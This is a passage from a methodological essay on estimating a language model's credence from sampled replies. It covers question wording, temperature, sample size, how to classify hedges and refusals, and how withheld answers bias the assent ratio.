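A model may answer "Is it the case that a glass of wine a day shortens life?" differently from "Does a glass of wine a day shorten life?" Scherrer and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over different wordings. They gave 28 models 1,367 moral scenarios, each with two possible actions. In 687 scenarios, one action was clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian instead of driving into them. The other 680 were hard cases, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother who wants to die.

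Scherrer and colleagues wrote three question templates and used each with the two actions in either order, giving six forms of each question. They sampled each form five times for the clear scenarios and ten times for the hard ones, at a temperature of 1, so each model gave 30 replies per clear scenario and 60 per hard one. A rule-based program matched the replies to the actions, and the researchers left out invalid replies. They chose sampling partly because several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, didn't give access to the token probabilities of their leading models at the time.

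In terms of the assent ratio, their method is

c = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K

where c₁ to c_K are the ratios for the K wordings and the weights w₁ to w_K sum to 1. Imagine that the wine model has a ratio of 0.64 with "Is it the case that …?", 0.76 with "Does …?" and 0.52 with "True or false: …". With equal weights the average is 0.64.

The objection is that someone has to choose the weights. Scherrer and colleagues acknowledge that the weights would ideally reflect how people actually ask such questions, but nobody has a good model of that, so the analyst must decide. They gave all six forms equal weight. With equal weights, the result still depends on which wordings are on the list. If the researcher adds two trivial variants of the true-or-false question, each also with a ratio of 0.52, the average of the five is 0.59, even though neither the model nor the range of ways to ask has changed.

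Keeling and Street accept that some form of averaging over wordings might answer their complaint, but they want an independent reason to think that the average would reliably reflect the model's credence. That seems fair, because although averaging helps by making the estimate depend less on one arbitrary choice of words, it can't remove a bias that all the wordings share.

An average can also hide differences between forms of the question. A ratio of 0.64 might mean 0.64 with every form, or 0.98 with one and 0.30 with another. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each scenario, the model's average uncertainty within each form and how much its answers differed between forms. Several small models seemed unsure even about the clear scenarios. Three of them, from OpenAI, were quite certain each time but changed their answer with the template or the order of the actions. Small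 models from Google and BigScience were unsure however the question was put, and only this pattern looks like a middling credence.

Because some replies are non-answers, the researcher must also choose whether to average the ratios for each wording or pool all the replies and calculate one ratio. If one wording gives a = 0.32 and d = 0.18 and another gives a = 0.38 and d = 0.57, their ratios are 0.64 and 0.40, which average 0.52. Pooling gives 0.70 / 1.45 = 0.48, because it puts more weight on the wording that the model answers more often. There is no obvious reason to think that wording better reflects the model's credence, so averaging the ratios seems preferable, provided each wording produces enough answers.

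### Temperature and restricted sampling

The estimate also depends on the temperature, by which a program divides the logits. For two single-token answers,

odds at temperature T = (odds at temperature 1)^(1/T)

If the ratio is 0.80, the odds of "yes" to "no" are 4 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 they become 16 to 1, and the ratio rises to 0.94. At a temperature of 2 they fall to 2 to 1, and the ratio falls to 0.67. As the temperature approaches 0, the program picks the most likely token every time, so even a slightly higher probability of "yes" looks like certainty.

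A researcher who knows the temperature can reverse this calculation for single tokens, but not for whole replies, because the temperature affects every token in the reply. The temperature also changes the number of refusals. In the wine model, most refusals begin with "I". If 20 other tokens equally share the 0.20 of first-token probability not taken by "Yes", "No" or "I", lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises "I" from 0.40 to 0.65, leaves "Yes" at 0.25 and lowers "No" from 0.15 to 0.09. Near 0, every reply would begin with "I". In Wang and colleagues' survey, refusals similarly became less common as the temperature rose.

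Keeling and Street argue for a temperature of 1. If a model has credences, they must be somewhere in its weights, whereas the user chooses the temperature. An estimate that changes with the temperature can't be a reliable sign of the credence unless one temperature is special. Keeling and Street suggest the one that developers used in training, which is 1. Training adjusts the weights to correct the model's predictions at that temperature, so the probabilities there are the ones the model has learned.

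They argue for unrestricted sampling for the same reason. Many programs use top-p sampling, which draws only from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches p. With p near 0, the model would give almost the same answer every time, whatever its credence. Setting p = 1 leaves every token's probability unchanged. Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely tokens, distorts the results in a similar way to a low p.

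This is a good reason to avoid other settings, but a weaker reason to trust the result. Keeling and Street say they have no positive account of why the distribution of answers should reflect the model's credence, even at the right settings. Fine-tuning adds to the doubt because it can change what the distribution reflects. Pre-training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of tokens in text. If a developer then rewards only correct answers, the model learns to give its best guess every time, and a temperature of 1 would reproduce that behavior.

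In practice, companies often restrict the sampling settings. Anthropic's OpenAI-compatible interface accepts temperatures from 0 to 1, while OpenAI doesn't allow custom values of temperature or top-p for GPT-6 Astra. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user quotes an error message stating that GPT-5 nano accepts only a temperature of 1, which is also the value Keeling and Street recommend. Earlier GPT-5 models rejected any top-p except 0.98, according to a user in the thread on GPT-5.2. A sample response from GPT-5.6 Sol in Cloudflare's documentation has the same top-p. This matters little for the wine model, but if a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.985, that token alone exceeds the threshold. The model will then reply "Yes" every time, and a researcher who counts replies will get a ratio of 1.

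### How many replies to collect

Of n replies, about n(a + d) will be answers, and each answer is an assent with probability c, the assent ratio. The standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the estimated ratio, is therefore

√( c(1 − c) / (n(a + d)) )

The wine model answers half the time and has a ratio of 0.64. With 200 replies, about 100 are answers, so the standard error is √(0.64 × 0.36 / 100) = 0.048. About 95 per cent of such estimates would fall within two standard errors of 0.64, between roughly 0.54 and 0.74. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many replies.

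The same ratio becomes much harder to estimate as the model answers less often:

| Share of replies that answer | Answers in 200 replies | Standard error | Replies needed for an error of 0.048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 200 | 0.034 | 100 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.048 | 200 |
| 10% | 20 | 0.107 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 4 | 0.240 | 5,000 |

If only 2 per cent of replies answer the question, the estimate is nearly worthless. With four answers, the proportion of "yes" answers can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and all four will be "yes" about one time in six. In about 2 per cent of such experiments, the model would never answer.

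Scherrer and colleagues' samples are small by this standard. If all the replies were valid and the ratio were 0.64 with every form, the standard error would be 0.088 for 30 replies and 0.062 for 60. Samples of this size are adequate for comparing models over hundreds of scenarios, because the random errors largely cancel out, but not for measuring a model's credence in one proposition.

The formula is unreliable when the estimate c is near 0 or 1. If all 100 answers are "yes", then c = 1 and the formula gives a standard error of 0, though the true ratio could easily be 0.98. A better rule is that when m answers all agree, the probability of the opposite answer is below about 3/m with 95 per cent confidence. After a hundred straight assents, we can therefore conclude only that the ratio is above about 0.97. Showing that it is above 0.999 would take about 3,000 straight assents, so reading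 the token probabilities takes far less computation, if the interface allows it.

Collecting more replies does not reduce the error from the choice of wording. The three wordings of the wine question had ratios of 0.64, 0.76 and 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.12. If they are a random sample of the ways someone might ask, their average has a standard error of 0.12 / √3 = 0.069 from the choice of wordings alone. Combining this with the sampling error of 0.048 from 200 replies gives a total standard error of 0.084. Even with unlimited replies the error would be 0.069, so a researcher who has already collected a few hundred would do better to add more wordings of the question.

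## Sorting replies into assent, dissent, hedges and non-answers

To count assents and dissents, a researcher needs rules to sort replies into those that affirm the proposition p, those that deny it and those that do neither. Most replies are easy to sort, but some refusals begin with the same words as answers. If the rules always misclassify these refusals in the same way, collecting more replies won't remove the error.

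### A coding scheme

The main rule is to classify a reply by what it implies about p as a whole, regardless of its first word. Replies to the question "Is it the case that a glass of wine a day shortens life?" could be sorted into the following classes, where everything from "Refusal" down is a non-answer.

| Class | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assent | The reply affirms p | "It does, even at one glass." |
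| Dissent | The reply denies p | "One glass is harmless." |
| Hedge | The reply leans towards or away from p, or gives p a probability | "I doubt it." |
| Refusal | The model declines to say whether p is true | "I can't give medical advice." |
| No verdict | The model professes ignorance or calls the evidence inconclusive | "The studies disagree, so I can't tell." |
| Rejected question | The reply disputes the question or finds it too unclear to answer | "That depends on what you mean by a glass." |
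| Bare disclaimer | The reply describes the model's role or limits and stops there | "Please note that I can make mistakes." |
| Off-topic text | The reply has no bearing on p | "Red grapes ripen in September." |

A reply that contains both an answer and a disclaimer counts as the answer. Wang and colleagues followed this rule when they labelled survey replies by hand. When one model chose "somewhat favorable" as its view of NATO and then added that it had no personal opinions, they recorded the choice. But a reply that takes back its answer, such as "Yes, or rather, I shouldn't comment", counts as a refusal.

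In "No, I can't discuss that", the word "no" responds to the request for an opinion and implies nothing about wine. One test is to replace "No" with "Sorry". If the meaning stays the same, the reply is a refusal. "No, and I can't discuss it further" is a dissent, because the replacement would remove the denial. The Yes-No approximation counts both replies as dissents because it uses only the first token.

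Negative questions cause a similar problem. Suppose the researcher asks, "Is it the case that a glass of wine a day does *not* shorten life?" The reply "No, it doesn't" affirms the proposition even though it begins with "no", and a bare "No" could either affirm or deny it. Tests of coherence depend on questions of this kind. Asking "Is it false that a glass of wine a day shortens life?" makes a bare "No" somewhat clearer, but the researcher should still read the rest of any longer reply.

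Some replies correct a premise of the question. If someone asks whether France's ban on wine has lengthened lives, a good reply is that France has not banned wine. Bertrand Russell would have called the claim that the ban has lengthened lives false, which makes the reply a dissent. P. F. Strawson held that when such a premise fails, the question of truth or falsity doesn't arise. Strawson's view is more convenient here, and it seems better to record the reply as a rejected question. On Russell's view, the same correction would also be a dissent from the claim that the ban has failed to lengthen lives, if that claim implies that there is a ban. The model's inferred credences in the two claims would then both be close to 0, and the model would look incoherent because it corrected the mistake.

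A reply that argues both sides is an assent or a dissent if it reaches a conclusion, a hedge if it only leans one way, and otherwise a no-verdict reply. Wang and colleagues' labels show how hard it is to sort such replies consistently. The annotators labelled one reply a refusal and another uninterpretable, though neither gave a verdict. The first began by saying the model had no opinions, and set out what different people believe about whether men or women in high office are better role models. The second explained that being an evangelical Christian could help people get ahead, hold them back or do neither.

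Whether a reply counts as assent can also depend on p. Hofweber and colleagues allow for this, though they doubt that there are plausible cases. "Only if you drink more than that" may be one. It is a dissent if the question is whether one glass of wine a day shortens life, but an assent if the question is whether wine can ever shorten life, so a fixed list of assenting phrases would misclassify it in one of the two cases.

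It helps to write the rules down before looking at the results and to have two people apply them independently. In Wang and colleagues' study, a second annotator reviewed and refined the first one's labels. This catches slips but is a weak test of the rules, because the second annotator has already seen the first one's label. If two people working separately often disagree about one kind of reply, the rule for that kind needs rewriting.

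### The dispute over hedges

Hofweber and colleagues leave both hedges and expressions of certainty, such as "I am sure that p", out of a and d so that they can test a model's stated confidence against its credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only "p" is an assent and the rest is a comment on the model's own state. This works for expressions of certainty but not for "probably p", which contains no plain assertion of p.

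Keeling and Street object that the reason for ignoring "triangle", that it expresses no attitude to p, doesn't apply to "probably", "unlikely" or "unsure". They give the example of a model that says "yes" with probability 0.70 and "probably" with probability 0.12, and doubt that there is any clear way to combine the two. Suppose that the remaining 0.18 goes to "no". There are at least three ways to calculate a credence:

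| Treatment of "probably" | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.18) | 0.795 |
| Count it as assent | (0.70 + 0.12) / 1 | 0.82 |
| Score it as 0.7 | (0.70 + 0.7 × 0.12) / 1 | 0.784 |

The last method generalises easily. If plain assents have probability a₀, plain dissents d₀ and a hedge h, and the hedge expresses a credence of v, then

c = (a₀ + vh) / (a₀ + d₀ + h)

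Scoring a hedge at v adds vh to assent and (1 − v)h to dissent. The estimate then lies between v and the ratio without the hedge, here 0.795, so scoring "probably" as 0.7 gives a lower estimate than leaving it out. Leaving a hedge out has the same effect as scoring it at that ratio.

The choice hardly matters in this example, but it can matter a great deal when hedges are common. Suppose 98 per cent of a model's replies are "probably", 1.9 per cent are "yes" and 0.1 per cent are "no". Leaving out the hedges gives a ratio of 0.95, which reflects only 2 per cent of the replies and ignores the model's usual answer. Including them, with "probably" scored as 0.7, gives 0.705.

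Keeling and Street's deeper worry is that the probability of a reply and the strength of the attitude it expresses are two different scales. The formula combines them by averaging the expressed attitudes, counting "yes" as 1, "probably" as 0.7 and "no" as 0. This gives a sensible result of 0.7 both for a model that always says "probably" and for one that says "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. But a model that says "probably" 70 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise gets 0.49, and it is far from obvious that this model is almost exactly undecided. It may have two conflicting views that no single number describes.

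The right way to treat hedges seems to depend on the purpose. To find out whether a model overstates its confidence, a researcher should follow Hofweber and colleagues and leave hedges out of the estimate. For most other purposes, Keeling and Street's objection is convincing, and hedges should count. Reporting the estimate both ways takes little extra work and shows how much the choice affects the result.

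### Putting numbers on hedging words

Scoring a hedge requires a value for v, and studies of what people take such words to mean are an obvious source. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compiled values for 115 expressions from psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings for each. "Toss-up" is 0.50 and "definite" is 0.99. When a reply contains several hedges, Duan, Liu and colleagues average the values, because listeners tend to do the same.

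However, models may not use these words as people do. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers from 0 to 100 on eleven expressions, ten times each, in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*. On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 in earlier studies of people. Those human answers fall into two groups, one near zero and one near 50, presumably because "It's possible" can mean either that p has a fair chance or only that nothing rules it out. A researcher might do best to treat "It's possible" as a no-verdict reply, or to try both values.

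Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was consistent with itself. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answer was within 4.5 points of the original number on average. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B were off by 27 or 28 points, which is worse than the average error of 25 they would get by always answering 50. Asking models like these what they mean by "probably" therefore makes little sense.

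Asking a model to score a hedge in its original sentence is also risky. Petridis and colleagues report that Belem and colleagues found that a model gives the same expression a higher number when it qualifies a statement the model believes. The score for "A glass of wine a day probably shortens life" would then depend partly on the model's belief about wine, not only on the meaning of "probably".

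Another approach is to infer the values from how a model uses the words, as Duan and colleagues do by choosing the values that best predict whether the model's answers are correct. The values that people give predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems. But values fitted to correctness are unsuitable for estimating credence. If a model is right 60 per cent of the time when it says "almost certainly", the fitted value will be close to 0.6, even if the model is thoroughly convinced of its answers.

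Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, avoid this problem by comparing the model's words with its consistency. For each sentence containing a hedge, they ask the same question again several times and find the share of new replies that don't contradict the sentence. They treat the average share for each hedge as the confidence that goes with it. This puts hedges and plain answers on one scale, which is what Keeling and Street found missing, but it assumes that consistency is a good measure of credence.

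The values don't carry over well from one subject to another. Across the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when they applied a word's value to new questions from the same dataset, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they applied it to a different dataset. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. In Keeling and Street's example, an error of 0.26 in the value of "probably" would change the estimate by 0.03, so the problem is serious only when hedges make up a large share of the replies.

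The connection between hedges and consistency can be weak even within one subject. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues measured it for three small models on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means the confidence of the wording is unrelated to the consistency of the answers. When asked to express uncertainty, the models scored between 0.55 and 0.59 on one set of questions. Eikema and colleagues then trained them on replies whose hedges matched the consistency of their answers, with "likely" for a consistency of 0.55 to 0.70 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90. The best version of each model then scored between 0.71 and 0.79. An ordinary model's choice of "probably" over "yes" is therefore rather weak evidence about its credence, even if Keeling and Street are right that "probably" expresses a real attitude when a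 person says it.

### What a non-answer can mean

The assent ratio treats all non-answers alike, but they can have very different implications for the model's credence.

A refusal may result from a policy. A model that has learned not to give medical advice can decline the wine question whether its credence is 0.05 or 0.95, so its refusal is no reason to move the estimate towards 0.5. The estimate should depend on how the model would have answered.

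"I don't know" looks more informative. One could score it as 0.5, like a hedge that leans neither way. If all the non-answers in the wine example were of this kind, the estimate would fall from 0.64 to 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.57. But not knowing is different from having a credence of 0.5. Someone who has examined a coin and found it fair has good grounds for a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads, while someone who is asked whether an unfamiliar chemical is poisonous has no grounds for choosing 0.5 over 0.3 or 0.6.

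Some theorists represent ignorance by an interval. A person whose credence in p runs from 0.3 to 0.7 would pay up to £0.30 for a ticket worth £1 if p is true, sell one for £0.70 or more, and do neither at prices in between. A person with a credence of exactly 0.5 would buy at any price below £0.50 and sell at any price above it. Such an interval describes the model's attitude, whereas the range of ratios that the missing answers might have produced describes what the researcher doesn't know.

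*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* applies the idea to models by fine-tuning several versions of one model on the same data and taking the lowest and highest probability that any version gives to each answer. The system commits to an answer only if its lowest probability is above the highest of every rival, and otherwise returns all the answers that this comparison doesn't rule out. Suppose versions of the wine model had assent ratios between 0.45 and 0.75. "Yes" would have a lowest probability of 0.45 and "no" a highest of 0.55, so the system would return both. On multiple-choice questions it committed to a single answer 73 to 91 per cent of the time, and 89 to 98 per cent of those answers were correct. However, the intervals come from disagreement between versions, and every version can say "I don't know".

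A different kind of reply suspends judgement, as when a model that knows the research on wine well says that the studies conflict. This shows that the model's credence, if it has one, isn't high enough or low enough for it to give a verdict. The credence need not be near 0.5. A scientist who is 80 per cent sure that a drug works may still call the question open, because 80 per cent falls short of what the field requires. Since the reply fits a wide range of credences, an interval again seems more accurate than a single number.

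When a question has a false premise, even an interval is the wrong way to represent the model's credence. For example, the reply that France has not banned wine doesn't express uncertainty about whether the ban lengthened lives. One solution is to add a third possibility, "neither", so that the credences in p, in its opposite and in "neither" sum to 1. A model that is sure there was no ban would then have a credence near 1 in "neither" and near 0 in the other two. If many replies reject a question's premise, it is simplest to rewrite the question.

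Off-topic text usually means the model has failed to follow the prompt. It carries no information about the model's view of p, but if there is a lot of it, the other replies may be unreliable too. If a model responds to a third of the questions about wine by listing grape varieties, its "yes" to another question may not be an answer to that question either.

We can't always tell from a reply's wording which of these is the cause. "I don't know" can be a polite way of following a policy, and in the experiment by Ling and colleagues, models often chose "Unknown" for logic problems that they mostly got right once that option was removed. So it is safer to label non-answers by their content and leave the explanation open. If the wine model's non-answers are mostly refusals, 0.64 may still be a fair estimate of its credence, but if they are mostly statements that nobody knows, reporting only 0.64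 leaves out the model's most common view.

### Classifying thousands of replies

Few researchers can read every reply, so most use a program to apply the rules. Wang and colleagues compared several such programs on survey replies from five chat models. They labelled 2,070 replies by hand, kept a fifth for testing, and measured how often each program chose the right option or correctly recorded a refusal.

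| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B with instructions only | 35% |
| Mistral 7B with four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B after fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

The string matching searched for an option letter followed by a full stop. Its accuracy ranged from 25 per cent for Llama 2 7B, which refused often, to 72 per cent for Llama 2 13B. Matching "yes" and "no" instead would count "No, I can't discuss that" as a dissent and might miss "It does".

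The 99 per cent figure comes from testing the classifier on replies from the same models, to the same kind of question, as the replies it was trained on. It could do worse on a new model that refuses differently. Mistral 7B is weak by current standards, so the low scores for prompting probably no longer apply. Liu and Cohan prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to pick out hedges in 300 examples they had labelled themselves. It found all the hedges, and 97 per cent of those it marked were correct. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 rate how confident replies sounded, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their own on 100 replies. Neither test involved telling refusals from dissents, so a researcher who relies on a prompted model should check that separately.

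### What errors cost and how to correct them

A few errors can have a large effect if they all go in one direction. Suppose the non-answers in the wine example are all refusals and the classifier labels a tenth of them as dissents. The measured dissent probability rises from 0.18 to 0.23, and the ratio falls from 0.64 to 0.32 / 0.55 = 0.58, even though the classifier has sorted 95 per cent of the replies correctly.

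Misreading refusals as dissents distorts the ratio more when the model refuses more often. If the wine model answered only a tenth of the time, with a = 0.064 and d = 0.036, the true ratio would still be 0.64. Reading a tenth of its refusals as dissents would add 0.09 to d and reduce the ratio to 0.34. Even a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy would give 0.58 if all its errors were refusals read as dissents. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, and the researcher needs to know which classes the classifier confuses.

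A hand-labelled sample can show this and correct for it. Suppose the classifier sorts 1,000 replies from the original wine model into 320 assents, 230 dissents and 450 non-answers. The researcher draws 100 replies at random from each group and labels them without seeing the classifier's labels. All the sampled assents and non-answers are correct, but only 78 of the 100 supposed dissents are real. The corrected number of dissents is 0.78 × 230, or about 179, and the ratio is 320 / (320 + 179) = 0.64.

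The correction also has random error. The figure of 78 per cent has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, which adds about 0.012 to the uncertainty of the ratio. That is less than the 0.021 that comes from having only about 500 answers. Some replies in the large group of non-answers may also be misclassified. A check of 100 found no mistakes, but the error rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, or 13 or 14 replies in the group. The ratio would be 0.62 if those were all dissents and 0.65 if they were all assents.

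The 78 per cent applies only to this question and this model, because it depends on how common refusals are. For the version that answers a tenth of the time, only 29 per cent of the supposed dissents would be real. The classifier's error rate, the share e of refusals that it reads as dissents, is more likely to stay the same. If r is the true probability of a refusal, then

measured dissent = d + e × r

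measured non-answers = (1 − e) × r

With e = 0.1, the original wine model's measured values of 0.45 and 0.23 give r = 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.50 and d = 0.23 − 0.05 = 0.18. If the classifier makes other kinds of mistakes, the researcher writes a similar equation for each class and solves them together.

This method can save labelling when there are many questions, but it is sensitive to small errors in e when refusals are very common. In the version that answers a tenth of the time, using e = 0.12 when the true rate is 0.10 would give a ratio of 0.80 instead of 0.64. With so few answers, it is simpler to read every reply the classifier labels as an answer, about 190 in 1,000, and a good sample of the rest.

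## How refusals and off-topic replies bias the estimate

Suppose a researcher has sorted every reply correctly and collected so many that random error no longer matters. The wine model's proportions are exactly a = 0.32 and d = 0.18, and non-answers make up the other half. The assent ratio of 0.64 can still be wrong, because these proportions don't show how the model would have answered if it hadn't refused or gone off topic.

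### Withheld answers

To calculate the error, we need an assumption about how non-answers arise. A simple one is that the model replies in two steps. It first arrives at an answer, which is an assent with probability c and a dissent with probability 1 − c. It then withholds an assent with probability r_A and a dissent with probability r_D, giving a refusal or some other non-answer instead. The researcher wants to know c and uses the assent ratio to estimate it.

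The assent and dissent probabilities are then

a = c(1 − r_A)

d = (1 − c)(1 − r_D)

Dividing one by the other gives a / d, which is the odds of the assent ratio:

a / d = c / (1 − c) × (1 − r_A) / (1 − r_D)

The odds of the ratio therefore equal the odds of c times a bias factor, which compares how readily the model gives an assent with how readily it gives a dissent. When r_A = r_D, the factor is 1 and the ratio equals c.

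This assumption treats c as the credence, which is wrong for a model that always gives its best guess. It also assumes there is a fact about how the model would have answered, which is doubtful because a chatbot that opens with "I'm sorry" may never have arrived at an answer. r_A and r_D then have to describe what it would have said if it couldn't refuse, and this may depend on how one stops it from refusing.

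Some evidence suggests that deciding whether to answer is a separate step from choosing the answer. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, had OpenAI and Anthropic models judge an informant who drew a coloured chip from an urn and reported its colour. The models stated the probability that such a report was truthful, where exactly 0.5 gave the report no weight. Many answers were exactly 0.5, but at most 1.4 per cent in any configuration lay between 0.5 and 0.6. More answers should have fallen in that range if 0.5 were merely the low end of a scale of trust. The prompt had described 0.5 as "no information", but the gap remained after the researchers removed that description.

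### When the ratio goes wrong

Let the wine model's true credence be 0.8. The table shows what a researcher would measure under five patterns of withholding.

| r_A | r_D | a | d | Non-answers | Assent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
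| 0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |

If the model withholds half of its assents and half of its dissents, the assent probability is 0.40, but the ratio of assents to all assents and dissents is still the true value, 0.80. Withholding 0.6 of assents and 0.1 of dissents gives the wine model's totals. The true odds of 4 to 1 are multiplied by a bias factor of 0.4 / 0.9 = 0.44, so the measured odds are 1.78 to 1, or a ratio of 0.64. Withheld assents account for 0.48 of the 0.50 probability of a non-answer.

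The assent probability is never above c, because withholding can only remove assents. The ratio is too low when the model withholds a larger share of its assents than of its dissents, and too high when it withholds a larger share of its dissents.

The share of non-answers is a poor guide to the size of the bias. If a model withholds 98 per cent of its assents and 98 per cent of its dissents, the ratio of assents to answers is still accurate, though measuring it takes thousands of replies. Even a few non-answers can matter when the credence is near 0 or 1. Suppose the credence is 0.95, and the model gives every assent but withholds 80 per cent of its dissents. Only 4 per cent of its replies are non-answers, yet the ratio rises to 0.99 and the odds rise from 19:1 to 95:1.

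The effect of a given bias factor also depends on the credence. With the wine model's factor of 0.44, a credence of 0.99 appears as 0.98, which is a small error. A credence of 0.6 appears as 0.40, so the model seems to find the proposition unlikely when it actually finds it likely. However, the factor doesn't change the order of propositions that share it. If a model has credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in two claims about wine and the same factor applies to both, the ratios are 0.64 and 0.40. Both are too low, but the odds of the first claim are still 2.67 times the odds of the second. Comparing similar claims within one model is therefore safer than reading either ratio as a credence.

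Off-topic text will usually bias the estimate less than refusals, since it is unlikely to replace one answer more often than the other. Cutting replies off at a length limit may cause more bias than off-topic text, because a model may output "yes" immediately but "no" only after a long account of the evidence. The limit would then remove more dissents than assents.

### How refusals make a coherent model look incoherent

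Refusals and off-topic replies lower the sum of the assent probabilities for p and not-p, even if the model is coherent. For example, if a model has credences of 0.8 in p and 0.2 in not-p but fails to answer each question half the time, its assent probabilities are 0.40 and 0.10, which sum to 0.50. In general, if a model fails to answer each question with probability r, its credences will appear to sum to 1 − r.

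The model in the example appears irrational only because of its refusals, and it doesn't actually hold credences of 0.40 in p and 0.10 in not-p. Holding them would be a serious fault. Hofweber and colleagues base the demand for coherence on a proof that James Joyce published in 1998, which uses the Brier score, the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the truth (1 for a true proposition, 0 for a false one). A lower score is better, and Joyce showed that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that score lower whatever the facts are. Credences of 0.40 and 0.10 score 0.37 if p is true and 0.97 if it is false, while credences of 0.65 and 0.35 score 0.245 and 0.845. Someone who aims at the truth therefore has no excuse for holding the first pair.

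Other rules of probability can appear to fail for the same reason. A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. Suppose the model has a credence of 0.6 that a glass of wine a day shortens life and raises blood pressure, and withholds only a fifth of its answers because this question sounds more technical. It assents with probability 0.48, higher than the 0.40 for the claim that wine shortens life.

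The assent ratio removes these illusions when the model withholds assents and dissents equally often, but can create a new one when it doesn't. Suppose the wine model tends not to endorse health claims of any kind, and so withholds 60 per cent of its assents and 10 per cent of its dissents whichever way the question is put. Asked about not-p, it assents with probability 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and dissents with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, a ratio of 0.10. Its apparent credences in p and not-p are 0.64 and 0.10, which sum to 0.74. Asking the negated question can thus reveal some kinds of content-dependent refusal, but a sum of 1 doesn't show that the ratios are right, since the incorrect ratios 0.64 and 0.36 would also sum to 1.

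### Refusals as missing data

Statisticians would treat withheld answers as missing data. Their usual classification goes back to Donald Rubin's work in the 1970s and depends on what makes a value go missing. *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), which uses language models to predict people's survey answers, gives formal definitions. If M = 1 means that a value is missing, then data are

- missing completely at random if P(M = 1) doesn't depend on any of the data
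- missing at random if P(M = 1) depends only on data that the researcher has
- missing not at random if P(M = 1) also depends on data that the researcher doesn't have, such as the missing value itself

The middle term, "missing at random", is misleading because such data can be missing very systematically, provided that the recorded information accounts for the pattern. *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?* (2019) illustrates this with translations. If translators skip difficult sentences, the missing translations are missing at random, because which ones are missing depends on the original text, which the researcher can see. If someone translates a sentence and then deletes the translation because of its content, it is missing not at random. The same is true of a language model's answer when the model refuses because of what that answer would have been.

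With one wording and fixed settings, the researcher records nothing else that varies between replies. The first two kinds of missing data are then equivalent, with r_A = r_D, and the ratio is accurate. If r_A and r_D differ, the answers are missing not at random. With several wordings there is a middle case, in which the model refuses some wordings more than others but withholds assents and dissents equally within each. This is another reason to average the ratios for each wording instead of pooling the replies.

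Whether data are missing at random depends partly on what the researcher has recorded. *AI-Augmented Surveys* removes answers according to people's age, income, religion and other characteristics, and calls the removed answers missing not at random because its method for filling them in doesn't use those characteristics. A researcher whose method did use them could call the same answers missing at random. For a language model, the equivalents include the system prompt, the date and anything the user has revealed about themselves.

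If r_A and r_D differ for a single question, more replies won't determine the credence, because the researcher knows only a and d and has to find the credence, r_A and r_D from them. The wine model's totals fit credences of 0.8 and 0.64, but they also fit a credence of 0.5 if the model withholds 36 per cent of its assents and 64 per cent of its dissents. The researcher can only find further evidence or calculate the range of credences that fit the totals.

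Survey researchers have long had the same problem with people who don't answer. According to *Can Large Language Models Revolutionize Survey Research?* (2026), whether a person answers typically depends on what the answer would be as well as on who the person is. To imitate this in a survey of disaster preparedness, the study deleted more answers from people who had done less to prepare.

Models refuse some of the questions that people skip. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares models with respondents to the European Social Survey, where the median respondent answered all 47 questions about values. People most often skipped the questions about their position on a left-right scale (14.9 per cent gave no answer) and about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work (13.2 per cent). At least one model refused each of these questions completely.

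Much research on models nevertheless leaves refusals out. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, calculated each model's opinions from the probabilities of every survey option except "Refused", which applies the assent ratio's method to multiple-choice questions. They reported the probability of refusal separately, so readers could see how much was missing. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) assumes that responses are missing at random, given what the researcher has recorded. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, excludes refusals from its main analysis and, as a check, replaces each with the most common answer to the question. For the wine model, the check would give 0.82. The check can only move an estimate further toward the more common answer, so it wouldn't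 reveal that the model had been refusing instead of giving the less common one.

### What refusals depend on

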